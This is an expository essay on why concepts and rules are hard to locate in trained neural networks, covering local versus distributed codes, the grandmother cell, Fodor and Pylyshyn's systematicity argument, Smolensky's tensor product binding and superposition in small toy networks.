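# Symbols, neural networks and the grandmother cell: why concepts and rules are hard to locate in a trained network

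## Symbols, units and the origin of the two problems

Artificial intelligence has two old ways of storing knowledge. A symbolic system stores it as discrete items that people can name and that explicit rules can move and combine. A neural network stores it as a very large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little, without anyone deciding beforehand what each number is for. It is hard to join the two kinds of system, and it is also hard to find a single element of a trained network that represents the concept of a cat. Both problems have the same cause, which a very small task can show.

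To store the sentence "cats chase dogs", a programmer might write CHASE(cats, dogs), a record with one slot for the relation, one for the chaser and one for the chased. The symbol "cats" is in the second slot, at a definite address in the computer's memory. The programmer can print what that address holds or overwrite it with "foxes", which changes the record to CHASE(foxes, dogs) and leaves every other fact unchanged. If the program has a hundred facts about cats, the same symbol appears in all of them, and a simple search finds each one.

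A language model receives the same sentence as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (suppose one token per word). It replaces each token with a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones, and puts the lists through dozens of rounds of arithmetic. At first "cats" is easy to find, because it has an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary. After a few rounds it is no longer easy to find, because the list for "dogs" now includes information from the words before it, the list for "cats" has changed too, and none of the numbers is labeled. Some of the numbers must differ between a sentence about cats and a sentence about foxes, since the model can continue the two differently. The difference could be in one number, in a few, or in small changes across thousands, and the model's design does not determine which.

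### Symbols, variables and rules

Suppose the program also has a rule: if CHASE(x, y), then FLEE(y, x). Here x and y are variables, placeholders that can take any value. To apply the rule, the program matches its record against the pattern CHASE(x, y), sets x to "cats" and y to "dogs", and writes a new record, FLEE(dogs, cats). It never uses any information about what cats are like. Given CHASE(blickets, dogs), which contains a made-up word the program has never processed, it writes FLEE(dogs, blickets) in the same way.

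The rule works because "cats" is a symbol, a discrete item that keeps its identity wherever it appears and that rules can act on by its form alone. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of symbolic AI, defined symbols as physical patterns that can occur as components of a larger structure called an expression (quoted in Rutgers University's *Lecture 2 Quotes*). A symbol must be some physical pattern in the machine, so it is fair to ask of any machine which pattern it is.

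### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of many simple elements, called units or neurons, and connections between them. Each unit puts out a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant specific to the unit. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units usually form layers, each feeding the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts units into input units that receive the information, output units where the results appear, and hidden units in between, which account for most of the difficulty in locating concepts and rules.

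Training sets the weights. It starts with random weights, a set of examples and a measure of error. For a language model, the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Calculus gives the amount by which the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The training procedure, called gradient descent, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. The error measure depends only on the output, so training does not reward a hidden unit for meaning something a person could put into words. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) treat it as a tenet of their approach to modelling the mind that the modeller discovers a network's internal representations rather than stipulating them.

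### Local and distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that became standard. In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing only. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Four units, each on (1) or off (0), are enough to show the difference.

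| | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| dogs | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| foxes | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| onions | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local code, the leftmost unit is the cat unit, but no single unit in the distributed code represents cats. The leftmost unit there is active for both cats and dogs, and only the whole pattern tells them apart.

The main advantage of the distributed code is that it generalises without an added process. Suppose the network learns that cats have fur by strengthening the connections from the active units to a "fur" output. In the distributed code, the active units for cats are the first two. Dogs share one of them and foxes share the other, so both now activate the fur output half as strongly as cats do, and onions do not activate it at all. In the local code, only the cat unit's connection changes, which has no effect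 on dogs or foxes. Hinton and colleagues make the same point with apes. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too, and in a distributed code the overlap between the two patterns produces that inference. A local code needs an added process for it, such as letting activation spread from each unit to units with similar meanings.

The distributed scheme also changes what it means to store something. A program's record of cats stays at its address whether or not the program is using it. In a network, activity is temporary, and patterns that are not active, Hinton and colleagues write, "do not exist anywhere". The network can re-create them because training has altered its weights, each of which helps to store many patterns. Plaut and McClelland therefore distinguish two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is which units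 become active when the network is shown a cat, and the second is which connections hold the knowledge that activates them. A network could use few units to represent a cat while the knowledge that activates them is spread over very many connections.

A representation is local or distributed only with respect to a particular set of things being represented. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this with a well-known model of reading that has a layer of letter units (one for each letter in each position) below a layer of word units. The word "time" switches on four letter units. The letter layer is local with respect to letters, because each unit stands for one letter in one position, but distributed with respect to words, because each unit takes part in many words. The same applies to the table. If we add "pets" to the list of things to represent, the leftmost unit of the distributed code becomes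 a local unit for pets. Any claim that a network does or does not have single-unit concepts therefore depends on which concepts the researcher looked for.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which have some parts that older networks lack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that suits people who want to analyze a model part by part.

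Each token has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. The list starts as the token's embedding, the numbers that the model's vocabulary assigns to it. Each later layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself.

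Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. A head first computes a "value" vⱼ = W_V xⱼ from the stream xⱼ of each token j. It then takes a weighted average of the values for each receiving token i, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, and adds W_O rᵢ to that token's stream. The weight Aᵢⱼ determines how much token i draws on token j, and the head computes it anew for every sentence by comparing the two tokens' streams. In "cats chase dogs", a head might copy information about "cats" into the stream at "chase". Elhage and colleagues show that separate matrices govern where a head copies from and what it copies.

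A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an older kind of network that transformers use as a layer. The MLP layer passes each token's stream through a row of hidden units and adds the result back to that stream, without moving information between tokens. It typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has numbers.

The difference between the residual stream and the MLP units matters when looking for a cat unit. If one rotated the stream, mixing all its numbers together, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no special reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean something. The hidden units of an MLP layer are different because the function f acts on each of them separately, so a rotation can't be compensated for in the same way. This does not force features to line up with single units,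 but Olah (2022) argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that it often encourages them to.

### The grandmother cell

The idea of one unit per concept is nicknamed the "grandmother cell", a term that began as a joke in neuroscience after the idea had already been proposed seriously. Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski suggested in 1967 that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, single cells that respond to something as complex as a face, a hand or an emotional expression. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to more and more specific patterns, and Konorski proposed that this progression continues up to gnostic neurons. He also drew on evidence from brain damage. Some patients lose the ability to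 recognise faces, for instance, and monkeys with lesions in one part of the temporal lobe do badly at telling things apart by sight. Konorski supposed that gnostic neurons for one category sit together in a "field", and predicted that damage to a field would take away recognition of that category.

Around 1969, Jerome Lettvin of MIT, who did not know of Konorski's idea, told his students a tall story about a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch. (The abstract of Gross's article gives 1967, but the patient in the story comes from Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, which appeared in 1969, so the later date fits better.) Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether animate or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. Portnoy, who is obsessed with his mother, comes to him, and Akakhievitch removes all of these cells. In the recovery room Portnoy remembers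 his father, the blintzes he ate on Thursdays and a red dress that walked around the house, but he has no idea who cooked the blintzes or wore the dress. He still has the general notion of a mother but no memory of his own. Akakhievitch goes on to study grandmother cells.

The phrase caught on so quickly that by 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow could criticise the idea without defining it. William James had written in 1890 of a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches. Barlow preferred a small number of cells for each percept and called them "cardinal" cells, because cardinals rank below popes and there are more of them. Saying that a colleague believed in grandmother cells was a way of calling the colleague's theory silly, and textbooks often used the idea as what Gross calls a "straw man or foil" for theories in which a group of cells codes each thing jointly.

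The idea of a grandmother cell is less crude than the mockery of it suggests. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, and Gross also allows for many cells that represent the same grandmother, all with the same preferences, so that losing one or two need not matter. However many such cells there are, each differs from a cell in a distributed code in that it does not help to code anything else.

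### Where the two problems meet

For a rule such as "whatever x chases flees from x" to operate on a network's activity, some part of that activity has to count as "cats", and it has to count as the same "cats" from one sentence to the next. The simplest candidate is a single unit. An engineer could read whether it is on, connect a rule to it, or set it by hand. Hinton and colleagues call such a unit a "handle", which makes it easy to attach a name to a concept and easier for the theorist to know what the parts of the network stand for. If trained networks were full of these grandmother units, both problems would be easier.

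Olah compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means working out what the program does without its source code. A line such as y = x + 5 cannot be understood until one knows what x and y represent. A compiled program has no variable names, so the engineer must decide which parts of memory form one variable and then work out what that variable represents. In this comparison, the network's weights are the program and its activations are the memory. A variable corresponds to a unit or to a feature direction, which is a weighted combination of units that together track one property. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has units, which is called superposition. When superposition occurs, the network's variables do not correspond to individual units.

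Still, solving one problem would not automatically solve the other. A network with a perfect cat unit and a perfect dog unit could fail to represent which animal chases which, because both units are active either way. This binding problem bears on systematicity, the property that whoever can represent "cats chase dogs" can also represent "dogs chase cats". A network can also have symbols without having cat units. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues presented distributed representations as one way of implementing rule systems and other symbolic schemes in parallel hardware, and thought it wrong to see them as a rival to such schemes. A pattern over ten thousand units can serve as a symbol if it recurs reliably and the rest of the network responds to it consistently.

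Akakhievitch recorded what the cells responded to, removed them to find out what depended on them, and questioned the patient about what he could still do. Network researchers do all of this, and they also train second networks to extract features, search the activity for variables and bindings, and build hybrid systems in which the symbols are explicit from the start. Each method answers a different question, so finding that a unit responds to cats does not show whether the rest of the network uses that unit.

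## Theory: why symbolic structure is hard to hold in a network

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn built a general argument on the difficulty networks have in representing which animal chases which. They claimed that connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, either gets thinking wrong or explains nothing new about it. They were writing about human minds, and the networks of the time were very small. Their argument still matters to anyone who studies trained networks because it specifies what a system must contain to count as working on symbols.

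### What a symbol system has that a set of nodes lacks

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system Classical if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Second, its processes respond to this structure, so a single operation applies to every representation with the same form.

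They compare two machines that both infer A from A&B ("A and B"). The Classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. Given "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)", it writes "(A or B or C)" by the same rule. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". (A node can be one unit or a pattern over many units, which in their view makes no difference here.) The expression "A&B" on the tape physically contains the expression "A", but the network's "A&B" node does not contain its "A" node. The "&" appears only in the label, and the network would run the same way if someone erased all the labels.

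A Classical machine can have all of its rules built into the wiring, with none written down, but the data those rules act on must be explicit. On this account, finding no written rules in a network is little evidence that it is not Classical. A researcher could establish that by showing that the network has no structured data.

### The argument, premise by premise

With that definition in place, the argument runs as follows.

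1. Thought is systematic, and probably also productive.
2. Symbol structure explains why it is.
3. A network without symbol structure leaves it unexplained.
4. A network with symbol structure merely implements a symbol system, so it is no rival to the Classical theory.

Productivity is the capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences with a finite brain. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that people have this capacity, but they knew that their opponents disagreed. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, had pointed out how badly people cope with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited memory, and noted that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But the dispute depends on whether a theorist may set memory limits aside, so they left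 it open and based their argument on systematicity.

Systematicity needs no such idealisation. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point from language to thought, and then to animals. It would be strange, they argue, if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They report no experiments on this, only that they are "prepared to bet", so the premise is much less certain for animals than for English speakers.

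Symbol structure would explain why a mind that can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The two thoughts would have the same parts, put together by the same rule. If each thought were a single unstructured item, having one would not guarantee having the other, just as knowing the word "rabbit" does not guarantee knowing the word "tree".

In a network made of unstructured nodes, the ability to represent one thought doesn't guarantee the ability to represent a related one. An engineer can build a network with a node for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", but can just as easily leave one of them out. Similarly, a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", since the two premises are separate nodes with nothing in common except their labels. A connectionist could postulate that real brains always contain both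 nodes of each pair. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this wouldn't explain what mechanism ensures that they do, and that the only known mechanism is a Classical one.

They don't object to a network that implements a symbol system. One can build a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of units and connections. But the theory of thought is then the theory of the symbols, and the network is only the hardware. Facts about units would matter to psychology about as much as facts about biophysics do.

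Fodor and Pylyshyn infer symbol structure as the best explanation of systematicity, and say that there "don't seem to be any others on offer". Their argument therefore depends heavily on the lack of competing explanations. A worked-out network that had structure without being a Classical machine underneath would weaken the argument more than any dispute over how systematic people are.

### The binding problem

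An obvious fix is to give the network units for items in particular positions. "John loves Mary" would then activate the units John-subject, loves and Mary-object, while "Mary loves John" would activate Mary-subject, loves and John-object, so the network could tell the two sentences apart. However, the units John-subject and John-object share only part of their labels. A network could have one without the other, so systematicity remains unexplained.

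Fodor and Pylyshyn find a worse difficulty in sentences with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on the units John-subject, loves, Mary-object, Bill-subject, hates and Sally-object. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same six. More specific units, such as one for the subject of "loves Mary", would separate these sentences, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

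Spreading each concept over many units does not by itself solve this problem. Suppose the pattern for "cup" includes an active unit for "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the handle is still not part of the cup symbol in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". The handle belongs to something like a definition of "cup", which does not show who did what to whom.

Adding up the vectors, or lists of numbers, for the words in a sentence loses their order. Suppose cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1) and chase is (0.5, 0.5). "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both add up to (1.5, 1.5). Different word vectors would not help, because addition gives the same total in any order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also come out the same, as would "if P, then Q" and "if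 Q, then P". A separate vector for every pairing of a word with a position would solve this, but they think language models are unlikely to use that solution, because the models would have to learn each pairing independently.

This is the binding problem, which the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg has written about in relation to the brain since 1981. In 2020 Klaus Greff and colleagues argued that it is the underlying reason artificial networks generalise less well than people do.

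Von der Malsburg (2023), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*, reads the John and Mary examples as illustrations of the binding problem and accepts them as a fair criticism of the networks of 1988, but he thinks the Classical side has not solved the problem either. To treat "John loves Mary" and "Peter hates Carl" as sentences of the same kind, a system has to register that John and Peter are persons and that loving and hating are relations between persons. People reading the formulas supply this knowledge without noticing. A machine would have to attach such features to each symbol, and in a network, keeping a symbol's features together is itself a binding problem. He adds that Fodor and Pylyshyn offer "not a single word" on how the rules of a Classical system come about.

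### Tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave an exact way to bind items to positions in a network. He had begun the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He described a structure as a set of items, called fillers, each paired with the position it occupies, called its role. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products called the tensor product. It then adds up the grids to represent the whole structure.

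In a small example, the fillers are cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and the roles are subject = (0.71, 0.71) and object = (0.71, −0.71). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Binding cats to the subject role gives a grid with the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0). Binding dogs to the object role gives the rows (0, 0) and (0.71, −0.71). The sum of the two grids represents "cats chase dogs", and the same procedure with the animals swapped represents "dogs chase cats".

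| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Bottom row | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |

The network still adds the codes together, but binding each word to its role first gives the two sentences different codes and preserves the information about roles that plain addition loses.

The network can also recover the fillers, which is called unbinding. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", it multiplies each row by the subject role, number by number, and adds the products. The top row gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, which is 1 after rounding, and the bottom row gives 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71, which is 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. The same multiplication applied to "dogs chase cats" gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs, and multiplying by the object role recovers the object. The role behaves like a variable in that the procedure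 doesn't depend on which filler is in the sentence. If a new filler, blickets, had the vector (0.6, 0.8), the network could recover it from the subject position in the same way.

A researcher who examines these four units without knowing the scheme will find them all equally strong in both sentences, at 0.71. The only difference is that the minus sign has moved from the bottom right unit to the top right one. The top right unit tracks a difference between two bindings. It is positive when cats chase dogs and negative when dogs chase cats, so the researcher could mistake it for a "cats as subject" unit. But in "cats chase cats" its two contributions cancel and its activity is zero, even though cats are the subject. The researcher has to combine both units in the top row to tell whether cats are the subject.

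If the role vectors were instead (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, the top left unit would be active only when cats are the subject. Smolensky treats such local codes as special cases of his scheme. Unbinding works equally well with either choice of roles, so a network can hold the same structure with or without units that a person could label.

### What the scheme costs

The number of units in the grid is the number of filler units times the number of role units. A filler vector of 1,000 numbers and a role vector of 10 need a grid of 10,000 units, which is manageable. The size becomes a problem when structures contain other structures, as in the sentence about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. If the network adds the grids for "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally", it gets the same total as for "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary", because both pairs contain the same six bindings.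 Smolensky notes the same difficulty with short strings of letters. The sum for ax and by equals the sum for ay and bx, whichever vectors one chooses.

To keep the clauses apart, the network has to bind each whole clause to a further role, such as "first clause" or "second clause". It does this by multiplying by a third vector, and if that vector also has 10 numbers, the code grows from 10,000 units to 100,000. Another level of nesting takes it to a million, so the number of units grows exponentially with the depth of the structure. This is still far fewer units than one for every sentence, and the additional roles work for any clauses, including new ones.

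Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The two roles in the example are at right angles, which is a stricter condition. If the object role were (1, 0) instead, multiplying by the subject role would return cats plus 0.71 of dogs. The roles would still be independent, though, so multiplying by (0, 1.41) would recover cats exactly. A third role for the verb would prevent exact unbinding, because at most two vectors of two numbers can be independent. In general, a network needs at least one role unit per independent role. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be quite accurate in practice when the roles are not fully independent, so a network may be able to work with fewer units if some error is tolerable.

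Other binding schemes avoid the growth in size by accepting some error from the start. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, use one called holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate developed in the 1990s. It binds two vectors by circular convolution. This is equivalent to summing the grid of products along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, so the result is no longer than either of the original vectors. A small dog becomes SIZE bound to SMALL plus SPECIES bound to DOG. To find the animal's size, the system binds the whole vector to an approximate inverse of SIZE. This gives SMALL mixed with noise from the other pair, which the system removes by picking the closest match from a library of known vectors. The method works well with long vectors, because two long random vectors are unlikely to be similar. But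 it needs the library, and its vectors are no easier to read unit by unit than the grid.

### Does this answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

Smolensky agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn that a network must represent structure if it is to deal with language. But he rejects their claim that such a network merely implements a symbol system, because the network he proposes would process the structure differently. A Classical machine would apply rules to a sentence's grammatical tree one after another, whereas Smolensky wants the network to work on the whole pattern at once, with many weak constraints acting in parallel on the units that make up the tree. In his view, symbolic rules only approximate this kind of processing. He writes that a network that copied a symbolic program exactly might run faster and survive more hardware faults, but would be "just as brittle" as the original.

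Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in a 1990 paper that a tensor product does not contain its parts in the way that "A&B" on the tape contains "A". When the network represents "cats chase dogs", the grid has no separate pattern for cats, and they argued that something absent cannot cause anything. This seems too strict a test for structure in a network. The multiplication that recovers the pattern for cats is a weighted sum, which is what units compute, so later layers can respond to the subject of the sentence without first extracting it as a separate pattern.

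A more serious difficulty is that a network doesn't have to use tensor products. Smolensky's scheme makes systematic networks possible, but unsystematic ones remain possible too, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that rules them out. This is a good objection to Smolensky's account of why human minds are systematic, although the Classical account has a similar gap if von der Malsburg is right that it never explains where the rules come from. The objection matters less to someone studying a trained network, who only needs to know whether that particular network has such a code.

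The philosopher David Chalmers offered what he called the simplest refutation, also in 1990. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that a network can implement a Classical machine, and such a network would be systematic. So any argument that no network can be systematic must contain a mistake. Chalmers argued that the mistake is the premise that networks lack structured representations, which treats distributed patterns as if they were single nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made an explicit exception for implementation, so this part of his reply applies only where they wrote as if no network could be systematic. His experiment is harder to dismiss. He trained one network to compress sentences into distributed patterns and another to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive form. The second network did this without first extracting the words, which a Classical program would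 do. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reject the same premise by pointing to the many attempts connectionists had already made to represent structure.

Whether a network counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument depends partly on how it got its symbols. *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013) discusses models by Robert Hadley and colleagues that had a dedicated node for each symbol, each role and each permitted combination of the two. These models behaved systematically, but they are poor counterexamples because their designers wired in the symbol system by hand. The paper proposes that networks may instead learn "latent" symbols, which exist as patterns of activity and are not visible in the layout of units and connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still call this an implementation of a symbol system, but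 finding a learned one would be important for explaining a trained network, because the explanation would have something definite to refer to.

Smolensky's construction proves that a network can hold symbolic structure without a unit for each symbol in each role, but not that training produces such a code. His paper includes a learning procedure that finds good patterns for the roles, but only after someone has divided the structures into roles and fillers. In 1990 he doubted that the learning rules of the day could discover representations of sentences at all. He added that if a network ever did, researchers would still have to work out how, because observing much simpler networks had not been enough to explain them. McCoy and colleagues now report that tensor products closely approximate the internal representations of several trained networks, including large language models. Establishing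 this took experiments on those networks, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether it is true.

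## Theory: why a concept need not have a unit of its own

A concept might lack a unit of its own because the network has too few units for every concept to have one. This reason is simpler than Smolensky's and doesn't depend on sentence structure.

### Patterns and directions

Under a local code, n units can represent n concepts. If each unit is on or off and any combination counts as a code, the same n units have 2ⁿ patterns. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, puts the number for 100 units at about 10³⁰, far more than the number of concepts anyone needs. He also calculates that the brain has too few cells to give each combination of visual properties its own cell. Vision is sensitive to at least six properties at each point of the image: orientation, intensity, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. If each has ten distinguishable values, there are a million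 combinations at each of about a million points. Representing them all would take about 10¹² cells, and the brain has about 10¹¹.

If cells overlap in what they respond to, far fewer are needed. In Feldman's scheme, each cell is finely tuned to one property and only roughly tuned to the other five, and the combination of active cells gives the exact values. This takes 1,920 cells per point instead of a million.

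The number of patterns exaggerates what a group of units can hold, though, because the group can be in only one pattern at a time. At the word "cats", a language model might have to track that the word is plural, that it names an animal and that it is the subject of the sentence. Current theory therefore counts feature directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network tracks, and its direction w is a list of n numbers, one per unit. The activity h of the units is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

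h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

To read one feature, the next layer multiplies h by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the products, as in Smolensky's unbinding. The readings are exact if every direction has length 1 and all of them are at right angles. But n units allow only n directions at right angles, so the network could represent no more features than with a local code. It can represent more if the directions only need to be almost perpendicular, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with n, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network that uses these directions stores its features in superposition. The drawback is interference, which means that the reading for one feature also includes a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

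The necessary overlap between features can be small. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a bound from 1974 which shows that, among d directions in m units, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical or exactly opposite. For 10,000 features in 1,000 units, that is 0.03. An error of 3 per cent is tolerable when one feature is active, but the errors can add up when hundreds are.

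### Five features in two units

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained very small networks to find out when superposition occurs. One network receives the strengths of five features, compresses them into two hidden units, and has to reproduce the five numbers. Each output takes a weighted sum of the hidden units, adds a constant (the bias), and turns negative results into zero. The features differ in importance, meaning that errors on some count for more in training.

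What the network learns depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it keeps four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Call the features A to E, and suppose that A points along the first unit. The two hidden units then have these values when one feature is active at full strength:

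| Active feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first unit is positive for A, B and E, and negative for C and D. A value of 0.31 could mean B, E or a weak A, so this value alone doesn't show which one is present. A researcher who recorded only from this unit would call it polysemantic.

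The two units together identify the feature. If B alone is active, the readings along the five directions are 0.31 for A, 1 for B, 0.31 for C, and −0.81 for both D and E. The output function sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings for A and C, but it also reduces B to 0.69, which the network can partly make up for by using longer directions.

The method fails when certain features are active together. If A and C are both at full strength, the units have the values 0.19 and 0.59, the same values that B produces alone at a strength of 0.62. The network's output then indicates B, which is absent, and misses A and C, which are present. A better readout would not help, because the hidden layer is identical in both cases. A and B can be active together without this problem, because their readings both rise to 1.31 and the other three are negative.

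So superposition works best when such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is independently active half the time, two or more are active in 81 per cent of cases. This falls to 8 per cent if each is active a tenth of the time, and to 0.1 per cent if each is active a hundredth of the time. Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off exactly for two features that share one unit, with one feature pushing its activity up and the other pushing it down. The network makes a mistake only when both are active, because they cancel and the unit's activity is the same as when neither is active. If each is active with probability p, the expected error is 2p², compared with p for a network that gives the unit to one feature and ignores the other. Sharing gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

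This requires the nonlinear output. In a linear network, every overlap between features causes an error, even when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never gains by storing more features than it has units. With the nonlinear output, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves think the neat geometry may be partly peculiar to their small models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains the geometry by proving that features must fall into separate, evenly spread groups if the network uses its full capacity, but this result is also about toy models. Elhage and colleagues also define "feature" only provisionally, as a property that would reliably get its own unit in a sufficiently large network, and they admit that this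 is slightly circular. By that definition, a concept lacks its own unit because the network was too small, which nobody can check by examining that network alone.

### Why single units keep a special status

The numbers in the table depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the whole pentagon would change the first unit's values but not the outputs, and the same is true of rotating a transformer's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has no privileged basis, and think it makes no sense to ask whether one of its units is interpretable.

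A layer has a privileged basis if its design makes the unit axes special, usually through a function that acts on each unit separately, as in an MLP layer. For example, if two units have the values (1, −1), a function that turns negative values into zero gives (1, 0). If one first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the function's effect depends on the choice of axes. Feldman had used this point in 1986 against the claim that local and distributed codes are equivalent because a change of axes turns one into the other. He argued that the threshold on each unit's output rules out this equivalence.

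A privileged basis encourages features to line up with units, because a function applied to each unit separately can then filter one feature without affecting the others. Superposition works against this, because when features outnumber units, they cannot each have their own. Elhage and colleagues think these opposing pressures explain why some networks have many units with a clear meaning and others have hardly any. Their toy models contained both units with a clear meaning and units without one.

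However, a unit can be polysemantic without superposition, a point also made in the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each lie along their own unit. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the features' directions stay perpendicular, so they don't interfere. Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with enough units for every feature, in which the random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same unit and training leaves them there. So a network may lack a cat unit because it has too few units, because of the choice of axes, or because of its random starting weights, and recordings from single units can't show which is the cause.

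### The superposition catastrophe

The collision between A and C is a small example of an older objection to distributed codes, the superposition catastrophe, in which patterns that are active together blend and become ambiguous. In the earlier four-unit distributed code, cats (1 1 0 0) and onions (0 0 1 1) add up to 1 1 1 1, and so do dogs (1 0 1 0) and foxes (0 1 0 1). The local code avoids this ambiguity because cats and onions give 1 0 0 1, while dogs and foxes give 0 1 1 0.

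Feldman calls the problem cross-talk and illustrates it with a grandmother at the White House. If the grandmother and the White House are each a pattern over all the units of a memory, seeing both at once garbles the patterns. His scheme for representing vision with fewer cells has the same weakness. When two objects appear at the same place, the cells register two sizes and two orientations but lose the binding, which is the information about which size belongs to which orientation.

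Feldman concluded that neither extreme could be right for the brain, because one cell per concept takes too many cells and a pattern over all cells allows too much cross-talk. The compromise is a pattern over a few cells. He cites a calculation by Willshaw, which found that a memory stays reliable if the number of active units per pattern grows only with the logarithm of the total number of units. A memory of a million units should use about 20 of them per concept.

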